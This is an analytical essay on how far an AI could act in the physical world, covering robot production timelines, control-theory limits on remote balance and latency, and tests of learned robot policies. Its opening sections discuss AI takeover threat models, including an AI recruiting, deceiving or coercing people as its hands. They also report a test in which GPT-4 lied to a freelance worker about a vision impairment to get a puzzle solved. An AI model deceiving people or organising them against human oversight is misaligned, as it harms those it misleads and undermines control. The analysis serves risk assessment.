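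The timeline for building 100 million robots depends heavily on the starting point. Counterpoint expects makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output doubled every year from there, the total ever made would pass 100 million in 2036, which would fit Cotra's ten years. IDC forecasts slower growth, to about 510,000 a year by 2030. Lee agrees that production can follow a predictable curve once a good design exists, and allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more. But he does not think today's humanoids are that prototype, so in his view those 10 to 20 years have not begun.

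### People as the AI's hands

An AI short of robots might use people instead. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that they would be dangerous because they could earn money and recruit allies on Earth through payment, deception, threats or promises. Karnofsky thinks a large number of AIs could do the same.

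People have already done small tasks for an AI. In a 2023 test by the group that became METR, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved an online puzzle for it. Researchers had helped the model use the freelance site. Following an AI's directions need not make people clumsy, since the human followers in the ultrasound experiment did about as well as a robot arm.

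Al-Sibai reports in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”* that Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken used the phrase "human meat robots" for people who work under an AI's direction. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he does not think people would put up with it.

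The main objection is that workers can refuse. They can ask questions, compare notes, go to the police or stop working, and a large group is hard to keep uninformed. Readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, disagreed about how much protection this offers. One pointed out that industries persuade large numbers of people to believe false things and act on them, so people are not a safe barrier between an AI and the physical world. Another answered that such movements consist mostly of true believers who recruit one another, and doubted that software could start one from nothing.

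*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* responds to Karnofsky, who imagined hundreds of millions of AI workers appearing within about a year. It questions whether anyone could manage so many, and whether they would be much use outside knowledge work. Its author still finds an AI takeover plausible, because they don't think a takeover depends on such numbers.

The help an AI can get from human labour depends on how many people it needs and for how long. For a single attack, one deceived courier or a few willing helpers might be enough, so a shortage of robots offers little protection. Running an industrial economy is much harder, though Cotra suggests that a mostly automated one might need only thousands of people, few enough for an AI to coerce or win over. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions.

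However, employers already pay those millions of people to do this work, so an AI whose aims nobody suspected would not have to recruit anyone to keep its data centres running. It would need to replace them only if people found out what it was doing and stopped working.

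## How much delay, data loss and silence a control loop can stand

A robot's body also determines how good a connection it needs. A standing humanoid starts to fall as soon as its corrections stop, while a parked wheeled robot can wait an hour for its next command. Networked control theory, which studies feedback loops over imperfect networks, quantifies this difference. Some of its limits apply however intelligent the controller is, because they depend only on how fast errors grow and how much information gets through. Others apply only to particular kinds of controller, and a better design can overcome them.

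### A humanoid as an upside-down pendulum

The simplest model of a standing humanoid is an inverted pendulum, with all the robot's mass at the top of a rigid rod that pivots at the ankle. Researchers model standing people the same way, and *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* puts a person's centre of mass 1.0 metre above the ankle. A reasonable height for a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ankle.

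If the robot leans slightly, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull grows with the lean:

acceleration of the lean = (g ÷ h) × lean

Here the lean is how far the centre of mass has moved sideways from the point above the ankle, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the centre of mass. An uncorrected lean then grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and p is the divergence rate:

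p = √(g ÷ h) = √(9.81 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 3.3 per second

At this rate an error doubles every 0.21 seconds and grows 27-fold in one second. A shorter robot falls faster, and if its centre of mass is 0.6 metres up, p is about 4.0 per second. The model covers small leans of a robot standing still, so it leaves out walking and stumbling.

### Balance needs very little data

Imagine that a controller in a data centre knows the robot's lean to within 1 centimetre. If it hears nothing for 0.21 seconds, its uncertainty doubles to 2 centimetres. A single bit of news, such as whether the robot is leaning further forward or further back than predicted, halves the uncertainty again. The link therefore has to deliver at least one bit every 0.21 seconds:

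minimum data rate = p ÷ ln 2 ≈ 4.8 bits a second

That is less than one typed character a second. A humanoid can fall sideways as well as forwards, so it needs about 9.5 bits a second for both planes of sway.

This result is a case of the data-rate theorem. In the theorem's general form, the minimum data rate is the sum of the growth rates of all the errors that grow by themselves; errors that shrink don't count. Below that rate, the controller's uncertainty grows faster than the incoming data can reduce it, so a more intelligent controller would not help. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter were among those who proved general versions for systems without noise. Nair and Evans, and separately Sahai and Mitter, proved similar theorems for noisy systems.

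These theorems assume a linear system, in which doubling the lean doubles gravity's tipping effect. For nonlinear systems, the same sum gives the data rate needed to hold them at a balance point. Recovering from any starting position is a different problem, so 4.8 bits a second would not necessarily be enough for a robot to recover after tripping.

Streaming camera video takes far more data than balancing requires. The three low-resolution cameras that Pohland and colleagues streamed used about 100 megabits a second, twenty million times the theorem's minimum for controlling sway in one plane. That minimum includes only information about the robot's lean, and almost all the data in a camera image is about other things. A motion sensor inside the robot measures the lean directly.

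Real balance controllers use much more bandwidth than the minimum, but much less than cameras do. A robot with 30 joints that reported the position and speed of each as 16-bit numbers 500 times a second would send 480 kilobits a second, about a two-hundredth of the camera stream. Bandwidth alone would therefore not stop a data centre from balancing a humanoid, but getting the data there on time is harder.

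### How late a correction can be

Proportional-derivative control is one of the simplest ways to balance a pendulum. It pushes back in proportion to the lean and to the speed at which the lean is changing. If the measurements are τ seconds old, then:

push = k × (lean τ seconds ago) + d × (speed of lean τ seconds ago)

The designer can choose the strengths k and d, but delay narrows the choice. Close to the limit, three conditions have to hold:

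- k must be greater than p², because a weaker push would lose to gravity.
- d must be greater than kτ, because otherwise the outdated push makes each swing larger than the one before.
- dτ must be less than 1 + kτ²/2, because otherwise the robot overreacts to movements it has already corrected.

The second and third conditions can hold together only if kτ² is less than 2. Since k must also be greater than p², this gives the longest delay that any choice of strengths can tolerate:

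longest delay = √2 ÷ p = √(2h ÷ g) ≈ 0.43 seconds

*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the equivalent formula for a uniform stick. A stick 1.35 metres long falls at the same rate as the humanoid and has the same delay limit. Shorter pendulums tolerate less delay. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* gives a critical delay of 0.226 seconds for a half-metre pendulum on a hand-moved cart.

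Other controllers can do somewhat better. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied all linear time-invariant controllers, whose response is proportional to what they measure and follows the same rule at all times. They proved that no such controller can tolerate every delay from zero to a value above 2/p, as Ringh (2018) states the result. For the humanoid, 2/p is about 0.61 seconds.

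A pendulum pushed at the ankle meets the conditions under which this limit is exact, so some controller can get as close to it as the designer likes. But Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they used to show this is impractical, because small errors in the model could make it fail.

There are two ways past the limit. A controller whose rule varies with time can in theory tolerate any delay. If the delay is known, a controller can instead use a predictor, which takes the last measurement and the commands already on their way and calculates where the body will be when the next command arrives. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models a person as using such a predictor to balance a stick.

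Noise limits prediction, because any error in the last measurement grows while the command is travelling. For the humanoid, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 2.7 millimetres after 0.3 seconds, 2.7 centimetres after one second and 74 centimetres after two. An AI model with a perfect understanding of physics would face the same growth, because it would start from the same imperfect measurement.

Jitter also makes prediction harder, because the robot's position when a command arrives depends on a delay that keeps changing. The robot can make the delay constant by holding back commands that arrive early, but then every command is delayed by as much as the worst case.

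### Why the practical margin is smaller

With a delay of 0.43 seconds, proportional-derivative control works only if k and d are exactly right. Kovacs and colleagues calculated how much longer the stick must be to allow for errors in k. With a delay of about 0.3 seconds, a perfectly tuned controller could balance a stick as short as 0.707 metres. The stick had to be at least 1.665 metres long if k might be wrong by 10 per cent, and at least 6.432 metres if k might be wrong by 50 per cent.

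The shortest length grows with the square of the delay, so these figures also show how much less delay a robot of fixed height could tolerate. For the humanoid, a possible error of 10 per cent in k cuts the delay limit from 0.43 seconds to about 0.28, and a possible error of 50 per cent cuts it to 0.14. Errors of this size can easily arise when a robot picks up a heavy box, which changes its mass and balance, or when worn or hot motors deliver less force than the controller commands.

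Kovacs and colleagues asked 27 beginners to balance a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse, while the software added delays of up to 300 milliseconds. For most of them, the shortest stick they could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the theory predicts. But all 27 needed a longer stick than a perfectly tuned controller would. This gap suggests that, on average, they could tolerate errors of at most about 14 per cent in responding to the stick's angle.

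By these figures, a fast wired connection with a 30-millisecond round trip leaves plenty of time to keep a humanoid standing. The Next Web reports typical cloud delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, which would use up most or all of the practical margin, even before counting the time that the sensors, computers and motors need.

Engineers still want a reply within 1 to 10 milliseconds at this layer, far less than 0.14 seconds, because the same onboard loop also keeps each joint on course and absorbs the shock when a foot hits the floor. Both happen much faster than the toppling of the whole body, which is all the pendulum describes.

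### Messages that never arrive

Losing a message is less serious if another follows soon after. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) worked out how many messages must arrive. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. In their model, each measurement has the same independent chance of arriving, and the filter fills the gaps with predictions.

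They found a sharp threshold. If an error grows by a factor of a between one message and the next, the average squared error stays bounded only when:

share of messages that arrive > 1 − 1/a²

Each further message lost in a row multiplies the squared error by a², but longer runs of losses are rarer. If the squared error grows faster than the runs become rare, its average has no upper limit. In one of the paper's simulations, a was 1.25, and the threshold was 36 per cent of measurements arriving. The error grew dramatically when 30 per cent arrived, but not when 40 per cent did.

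The formula is exact for a system with only one kind of growing error, such as the pendulum. For the humanoid, a is e^(3.3 × the time between messages), which gives these thresholds:

| Time between messages | Growth of an error in that time | Share that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1.07 times | 12% |
| 100 ms | 1.4 times | 48% |
| 200 ms | 1.9 times | 73% |
| 500 ms | 5.2 times | 96% |
| 1 second | 27 times | 99.9% |

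A link that loses most of its messages can therefore be good enough if the robot sends them often. Sinopoli and colleagues add that a very late message is effectively lost, so the share of messages in the last column has to arrive on time.

A robot can still fall when its average error is bounded, because it must keep its lean within a fixed range at all times and one large error is enough to knock it over. If messages are sent every 20 milliseconds and 12.4 per cent arrive, which is right at the threshold, the humanoid's controller would receive nothing for 0.7 seconds about once every 16 seconds. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, therefore studied a different measure, the probability that the expected error stays below a chosen limit.

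The assumption that losses are independent matters even more. If messages were sent every 20 milliseconds and half were lost independently, a gap of 0.7 seconds would happen about once in 43 years. If only 1 per cent were lost, but in blocks of one second, a gap at least that long would happen about every 100 seconds. Real wireless links are more like the second case, because handovers and dead spots interrupt many messages in a row.

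Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, modelled bursts of this kind as a link that switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In a simple version, nothing gets through in the bad state. The squared error still grows by a factor of a² with each lost message, so whether its average has an upper limit depends on how likely a bad spell is to continue. With a message every 20 milliseconds, the humanoid's average squared error has no upper limit if bad spells last longer than about 0.16 seconds on average, however rare they are.

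### How long a robot can go without news

During a complete outage, the time left depends on the size of the error when the link failed. The quantity that grows at the full rate p combines the robot's position and its movement:

total error = lean + (speed of lean ÷ p)

The ankles can bring the body back only while this total stays within the length of the foot. If they push harder than that, the foot tips instead. Taking 10 centimetres as the distance from the middle of the foot to its edge, a robot with a total error of 1 centimetre reaches the limit after:

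ln(10 ÷ 1) ÷ p ≈ 0.70 seconds

If the robot was standing still when the link failed, it has leaned only about 5 centimetres by then, but it is already moving too fast for its ankles to stop the fall. It would have to take a step and, with the link down, choose that step with its own computer.

| Total error when the link fails | Time until the ankles cannot recover |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.4 seconds |
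| 1 cm | 0.70 seconds |
| 3 cm | 0.36 seconds |
| 6 cm | 0.15 seconds |

Using better sensors to make the starting error ten times smaller adds only 0.7 seconds to the available time. A bump uses up that time very quickly. If it sets an upright robot moving at 20 centimetres a second, the robot's total error jumps to 6 centimetres.

Limits on the motors shorten these times further, because the correction has to grow with the error. In the simulated stick experiment, Kovacs and colleagues made the stick vanish from the screen for half a second. People then needed a much larger movement to save it than they had been making before. In half a second, an error in the humanoid's lean would grow about fivefold, and its motors might not be strong enough to make a correction five times the usual size.

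Outages on real networks last from a fraction of a second, during a handover, to hours, as in San Francisco's power cut. A humanoid that depended on a remote computer for balance would fall over in almost all of them.

### Bodies that can wait

A wheeled base can stop when the link fails. If its position is wrong by 1 centimetre at that point, the error will still be 1 centimetre an hour later. The same is true of a robot arm that holds its joints in place. Their divergence rate is zero, so the data-rate theorem sets no minimum data rate for keeping them stable.

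Middleton and Miller proved that, under linear time-invariant control, the delay a system can tolerate is limited only if the system has an error that grows exponentially or an oscillation that never dies away. A system that settles by itself can tolerate any delay, because its controller can simply do nothing. A system that stays where it is left, such as a cart, can also tolerate any delay if its controller is cautious enough.

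The longer the delay in a control loop, the more slowly the machine has to move to stay stable. If a remote controller moves a cart at a speed of k times its distance from the target, the cart settles only if k × delay is less than about 1.57. So k must stay below about 15.7 per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and below about 1.57 per second with a delay of one second. In practice it should be lower still to avoid overshooting. The cart can reach its target with either delay, but it takes about ten times as long with the longer one.

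Contact with hard objects is an exception for arms. Some remote-control systems reproduce the forces on the robot's hand in the operator's handle. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a survey of research needs for space robots, the engineer Thomas Sheridan explains that the system becomes unstable if the operator feels these forces continuously, after a delay, in the same hand that is steering. The arm is stable by itself, but the delayed feedback makes it shake.

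The surroundings can also change while a stable robot waits. A stopped car blocks traffic, and a pan left on a hot stove burns. A robot may therefore have less time to wait than the theoretical limit, which covers only how long it can keep itself under control.

### What a small onboard loop changes

Any mechanism on the robot that slows its fall, such as stiff ankles, relaxes all these limits. *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* models a standing person whose ankles' natural stiffness supplies 80 per cent of the force needed to resist gravity, without any signal from the brain. Ankles that stiff would cut the humanoid's divergence rate from 3.3 to about 1.5 per second and raise the 2/p limit from 0.61 seconds to 1.35.

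A working balance controller on the robot keeps a humanoid upright even when no instructions arrive, so a remote model can treat the robot much like a wheeled base with arms. The remote model has to choose where the body should go, but it doesn't need the robot's exact lean at every moment, and its instructions can arrive late.

This onboard controller needs little memory bandwidth. Figure's balance network has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, the chip has to read 20 gigabytes a second, about 7 per cent of what Jetson Thor's memory can deliver. It would read less from that memory if the network stayed in the small, fast memory on the chip.

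Urgent computations happen to be small, which helps designers, but they need not be. If a robot had to recognise a complicated scene within 10 milliseconds to stay upright, designers could not split its computing so neatly between an onboard chip and a data centre.

### Sending commands in advance

Packetised predictive control is a way to keep a machine moving through short gaps in the link. Instead of one command, the remote controller sends a whole sequence. It works in four steps:

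1. The controller receives a measurement and uses a model of the machine to choose the best commands for the next stretch of time.
2. It puts all of them in one message.
3. The machine stores them in a buffer and carries them out one by one.
4. When a newer message arrives, the machine discards what is left of the old sequence and starts on the new one.

With 50 commands spaced 20 milliseconds apart, the machine has one second of instructions. If the next few messages are lost, it continues with the plan it has. Time stamps let it skip commands that are out of date when they arrive.

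Robot learning researchers arrived at almost the same arrangement with action chunks. In the tests by Pohland and colleagues, the 30 actions the robot normally left unused in each chunk would have served as a reserve if the next chunk had been late. Packetised predictive control calculates its commands from an explicit model of the machine, so engineers can sometimes prove that the machine will stay stable as long as no more than a certain number of messages in a row are lost. Action chunks come from a learned policy, which has no such proof, so researchers have to test how it behaves when its observations are old.

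A buffer can supply commands when new ones don't arrive, but the later commands depend on a prediction, and the machine can't correct errors in that prediction without new observations. An arm reaching for a cup from a stored plan may miss by a centimetre if the plan was a centimetre out. If a humanoid tried to balance from a stored plan, the same error would grow tenfold in 0.7 seconds, even if the buffer held a full second of commands. Longer buffers therefore do very little for a falling machine, though they help stable machines a great deal.

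### Move and wait

People who control robots over long distances discovered a similar technique. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know whether someone on Earth could work a mechanical arm on the Moon. Sheridan and Ferrell measured how a delay affected the time to complete a simple task (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, 1963). In further experiments, Ferrell found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy (*Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, 1965). They made a movement without feedback, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one.

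This made their performance predictable:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and requires eight separate movements would take about 18 seconds with a one-second delay and 38 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, and delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg, each at an easy and a difficult level of precision. They could do every task by moving and waiting, and the time they took again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay added most to the final positioning, which required the greatest precision.

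Delay does not always make remote control less accurate. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (1983), Pennington had people at NASA's Langley Research Center use a simulated arm to insert a probe into a series of holes. He told them that accuracy mattered more than speed. Once the delay reached a quarter of a second, they stopped moving the arm continuously and began to move, wait and move again. The task took longer in proportion to the delay, but the probe was as well aligned with a two-second delay as with none.

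The delay at which people switch to moving and pausing depends on the task. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports that people in a path-tracing test designed with remote surgery in mind switched only when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. When the experimenters set the pace to prevent pausing, accuracy fell substantially above that delay, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

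Moving and waiting works because the arm and the objects stay still during the wait. It doesn't work for balancing a stick or with a moving conveyor belt, because the stick and the belt keep moving. AI models face the same trade-off, and GPT-6 Astra moved and waited in much the same way in the *VICTR* pilot study. A faster model would take less time to choose each movement, but it would still have to wait for the result to arrive over the network.

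An operator can avoid some waits by predicting the result of a movement. Sheridan describes a display that draws the arm's predicted position over the delayed video, so the operator can make several movements with confidence before stopping to check. A remote AI model with a good internal simulation of the arm could do the same.

### Giving goals instead of movements

A more thorough remedy is to wait less often. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) studied how to perform complicated tasks on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth. Under supervisory control, a person gives a remote machine goals, plans and limits, and reads its reports. A computer at the machine uses its own sensors to do the work. For example, the person sends "put the peg in the hole" once, and the machine makes the small corrections itself.

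A robot that waits for each new instruction loses less time when each instruction covers more work. With a two-second delay, a robot that needs a new instruction for every one-second movement takes three times as long as it would with no delay. If each instruction covers 20 seconds of work, the same delay adds only 10 per cent. The robot can avoid this wait too if its supervisor sends the next instruction before the current one is finished.

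Early tests supported the idea. Hill and Bliss, of the Stanford Research Institute, built a system that let an operator program the movements of a remote arm. It had an advantage over direct control both with a three-second delay and with no delay. Sheridan writes that such a system can help even without a long delay because an arm that is about to drop something or hit an obstacle may need to react faster than a distant person can. Sheridan also notes that one command station can supervise many robots, since each needs attention only part of the time.

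An AI planner in a data centre and a motor model on a robot form the same arrangement, with the AI as the supervisor. The older systems could only do what their programmers had prepared, so the human supervisor had to break unfamiliar work into very small steps. As onboard motor models learn to handle more situations, each instruction can cover more of the task and the robot depends less on the link.

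### Remote balance and remote planning

Suppose a link carries 100 kilobits a second, takes half a second for a round trip and goes silent for two seconds every few minutes. Its bandwidth is about 10,000 times what the data-rate theorem requires for balancing the humanoid in both planes, but its delay exceeds the 0.43-second limit for proportional-derivative control. A predictor might compensate for the delay, but during each silence an error of 1 millimetre would grow to 74 centimetres. Unless the robot could balance without the link, it would fall every few minutes, however capable the remote AI model was.

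A planner could use the same link with little trouble, since a two-second silence would only delay an occasional decision. Nothing in the theory prevents a planner from working with delays of minutes, if the robot can keep itself safe and the job can wait.

If the link is cut, a robot whose balance depends on a data centre would therefore collapse within a second or two. A humanoid with its own balance controller would stay standing and could finish its last instruction, but it would receive no new plans until the link returned. Since the controller needs so little computing power, robot makers have good reason to put it on the robot, and a misaligned AI directing such robots would rarely need to balance them remotely.

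The theory is less useful for the layer between balance and planning. An arm reaching for a cup is stable, so delay won't make it fall, but it can still miss if the cup has moved. How often it misses depends on how quickly the scene changes and how well a learned policy copes with old images, and the pendulum equations don't include either factor.

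## How much delay learned robot policies can stand

Most tests of robot policies cannot show how much delay hurts performance, because nothing in them moves except the robot. In LIBERO, for example, a popular set of simulated household tasks, if the model takes an extra second to choose its next actions, the arm waits, and the bowl it is reaching for is still in the same place when the actions arrive. The robot finishes later but succeeds about as often.

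*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted four LIBERO tasks so that the targets moved. A simulated arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, put a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets moved in closed loops at constant speeds of between 1 millimetre and 20 centimetres a second. The paper tested three VLAs as controllers for the arm: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2.

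The simulated arm performed 20 actions a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. The experimenters simulated a latency of 100 milliseconds by making the arm hold still for two steps while the target kept moving. They extended the deadline so that the arm would not run out of time merely because of these pauses. They ran each combination of task, speed and latency 200 times.

When the target was almost still, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 metres a second, 100 milliseconds cut its success at setting the bowl on the plate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. The same latency at the same speed reduced success much less, from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent, when the robot had to pick up a moving bowl.

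### Old images and pauses

Latency hurts in two ways. It makes the robot act on older images, and it makes the robot stand still while it waits. If the robot carries out H actions from each chunk and the latency is L steps, the average age of the image behind an action is:

average staleness = (H − 1) ÷ 2 + L

In these tests H was five. Without latency, the first action in a chunk uses a fresh image and the fifth uses one that is four steps old, so the average age is two steps, or 100 milliseconds. A latency of 100 milliseconds adds two steps to every action and doubles the average to 200 milliseconds. In that time, a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second travels 2 centimetres. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, which leaves only 1 centimetre for the arm's own error. The basket is 12.2 centimetres wide, so it allows a much larger error.

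By this formula, a robot can also act on stale observations without a network. A robot that carries out 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions a second acts on images that are 240 milliseconds old on average, even if its model takes no time to run.

Pauses matter most when the robot has to keep up with a moving target. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, the arm moved for five steps and then stood still for four, and its average speed as it approached the basket fell by 34 per cent. The three policies had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects. π0.5 moved the hand at almost the same speed however fast the target was going, and did not speed up to compensate for the pauses.

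Wen and colleagues found that latency makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. They expressed this as an equivalent speed:

equivalent speed = real speed × (1 + a × extra staleness ÷ normal staleness + b × waiting steps ÷ H)

Here a is the task's sensitivity to old images and b is its sensitivity to pauses. A latency of 100 milliseconds doubles the normal staleness and makes the robot wait two steps for every five actions. The table's last column applies the formula to a target moving at 0.1 metres a second.

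| Task (π0.5) | a | b | As hard as this speed with no latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a bowl on a moving plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.146 m/s |
| Pick up a moving bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.126 m/s |
| Drop a package into a moving basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.128 m/s |
| Open a moving drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.153 m/s |

This formula's predictions for π0.5 were typically off by about 6 percentage points from the measured success rate. The formula worked badly for GR00T, which often failed because the target started in an unfamiliar place, even when the target was barely moving.

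Latency can still limit a policy trained on moving objects. In a second simulator, Wen and colleagues tested DynamicVLA, which its developers had trained on such objects. Without latency, it dropped a can into a moving box at least half the time at box speeds up to 0.21 metres a second. With 240 milliseconds of latency, that limit fell to 0.13 metres a second.

Another test measured the effect of latency on a small real arm controlled by MolmoAct2, with only five attempts per condition. The arm never failed when the target stood still. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres a second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds cut successful attempts from three in five to none.

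All these tests kept the latency constant, so they say nothing about jitter or outages.

### Moving while the model computes

Under asynchronous execution, the robot requests the next chunk of actions before it finishes the current one, so it never has to stop. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the actions whose time has already passed and carries out the rest.

This removes the pauses but does not by itself make the images any newer. In the simplest version, which Wen and colleagues call lazy execution, the robot asks for each chunk as late as it can, and the staleness formula gives the same result as for a robot that stops. Any improvement must therefore come mainly from the continuous motion. The improvement can be large. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres a second and a latency of 200 milliseconds, lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent and MolmoAct2's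 from 57 to 92 per cent, but GR00T's by only two points.

The robot can also get fresher images by starting a new run of the model as soon as the last one ends. For a latency of L steps, the average staleness is then (3L − 1) ÷ 2 steps. With a latency of 50 milliseconds, or one step, this is 50 milliseconds, half that of a robot with no latency that carries out five actions per chunk. On a plate moving at 0.125 metres a second, this continuous schedule raised success from 51.5 to 70 per cent.

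At that latency, a robot on the continuous schedule requests 20 chunks a second, while one that stops and waits requests about three. The continuous schedule therefore uses more computing time, and a server could support far fewer robots. Its benefit also shrinks as latency grows. At 200 milliseconds, the average staleness is 5.5 steps, compared with 6 for lazy execution, and neither schedule reliably restored π0.5's success with the moving plate or the moving bowl.

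Asynchronous execution also requires chunks that last longer than the delay. When Pohland and colleagues ran DreamZero, whose chunks cover 1.6 seconds of motion, each run took 6.2 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, and 19.3 seconds on a Jetson Thor. On either processor, the robot would run out of actions before the next chunk was ready, however the runs were scheduled.

### Joining one plan to the next

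A robot can jerk when it switches plans in mid-movement. Suppose its current chunk of actions takes the arm over an obstacle, while the new chunk, which the model computed from a slightly later image, takes it underneath. Either would work on its own, but switching from one to the other jerks the arm violently, and averaging them sends it into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, addressed this with a method called real-time chunking. It borrows from inpainting, a technique in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. The method works as follows:

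1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, it sends a new image to the model.
2. The software assumes that the answer will take as long as the slowest of the recent ones.
3. It freezes the actions that the robot will perform in that time, because it is too late to change them.
4. The model generates the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the frozen part. It stays close to the old plan at first and is freer to depart from it further ahead.
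5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives.

The method needs no retraining and works with any policy that generates actions by gradually refining random noise, as π0.5 does. Like packetised predictive control, it covers the delay with a stored sequence of commands.

Black and colleagues tested it on a real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5 from a computer on the local network. The total delay was about 110 milliseconds. To imitate a larger model or a distant data centre, they also ran tests with 100 and 200 milliseconds added, for totals of about 210 and 310. The six tasks included striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. Across all the methods they compared, the robot made 480 attempts in 28 hours.

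As the delay grew, the robot's rate of progress did not fall with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily when the robot stopped between chunks. A third approach, averaging overlapping plans, made the arms shake so badly at the two longer delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also led to fewer mistakes than stopping between chunks. Its advantage was large in the match task, where the robot could not try again.

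This is good evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds need not stop a robot from doing delicate work. But shirts, pillows and cables mostly stay where they are, so these tasks, like those in LIBERO, show little of the effect of old images. The team also tested faster tasks in simulation, including throwing, catching and balancing, and real-time chunking's advantage over the alternatives grew as the delay increased. They did not test the method on a real walking robot.

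The delay also cannot exceed half the length of a chunk. π0.5's chunks last one second on this robot, so the limit is 500 milliseconds. Jitter also leaves less room under that limit, because one slow reply makes the software freeze more actions the next time.

Later methods train the policy to expect delay. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, point out that even with smoothed joins, the arm may not be where the model expected when a new plan takes over, because the robot keeps performing actions from an older plan while the model computes. They retrain the policy with a random delay in each round and judge it only on the actions that a robot with that delay would carry out. As training goes on, the policy works less from perfect demonstrations and more from its own imperfect plans. They report higher success rates than earlier methods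 in 12 simulated tasks and three real settings. Their method adds no computing time when the robot is working, whereas real-time chunking lengthened each run of π0.5 from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Another method, VLASH, predicts where the arm will be when the new actions begin, based on the actions already under way, and gives the model that position as input. This corrects for the robot's own movement but not for anything else that moves.

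### Onboard, nearby and distant computers

Wen and colleagues used their simulation to compare places where π0.5 could run. They combined measured computing times with the network delays that Jiang and colleagues had estimated for VLA-Perf, and gave each computer the schedule that suited it best. The task was to set a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres a second.

| Where π0.5 runs | Latency | Success |
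|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Jetson Thor, on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Shared data-centre GPU, over 5G | 43 ms, five requests a second at most | 82.0% |
| Data-centre GPU in a slow, distant cloud | 218 ms | 41.5% |

A nearby server did better than Thor, the robot's own computer, and a distant one did about half as well. The simulator rounded every latency up to a multiple of 50 milliseconds, which exaggerates the gap between Thor and the nearby server, but the distant server's shortfall is too large for rounding to explain. So when the target is moving, a faster chip in a distant data centre does not make up for the network delay, at least with a model as small as π0.5, which Thor can run quickly.

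Slow onboard computing causes the same problem as a slow network. Pohland and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to make two small arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds. They used real-time chunking throughout.

| Computer | Time to compute a chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A100, in the cloud | 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 80% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, the previous generation | 440 ms | 30% |

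With the Orin, the robot usually failed while picking up the tape or handing it over, when an error of a few centimetres was enough to miss or drop it. Black and colleagues saw no loss in performance at a delay of about 310 milliseconds, so 440 milliseconds may have been too long for real-time chunking to compensate for on these arms, although the two teams used different robots and tasks.

A working robot also has to run more than an action model. With the operating system and the models for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects, the full set needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, even without a world action model such as DreamZero. That fits in Thor's memory but not in the 32-gigabyte Orin's. Swapping models in and out of memory would take many seconds each time.

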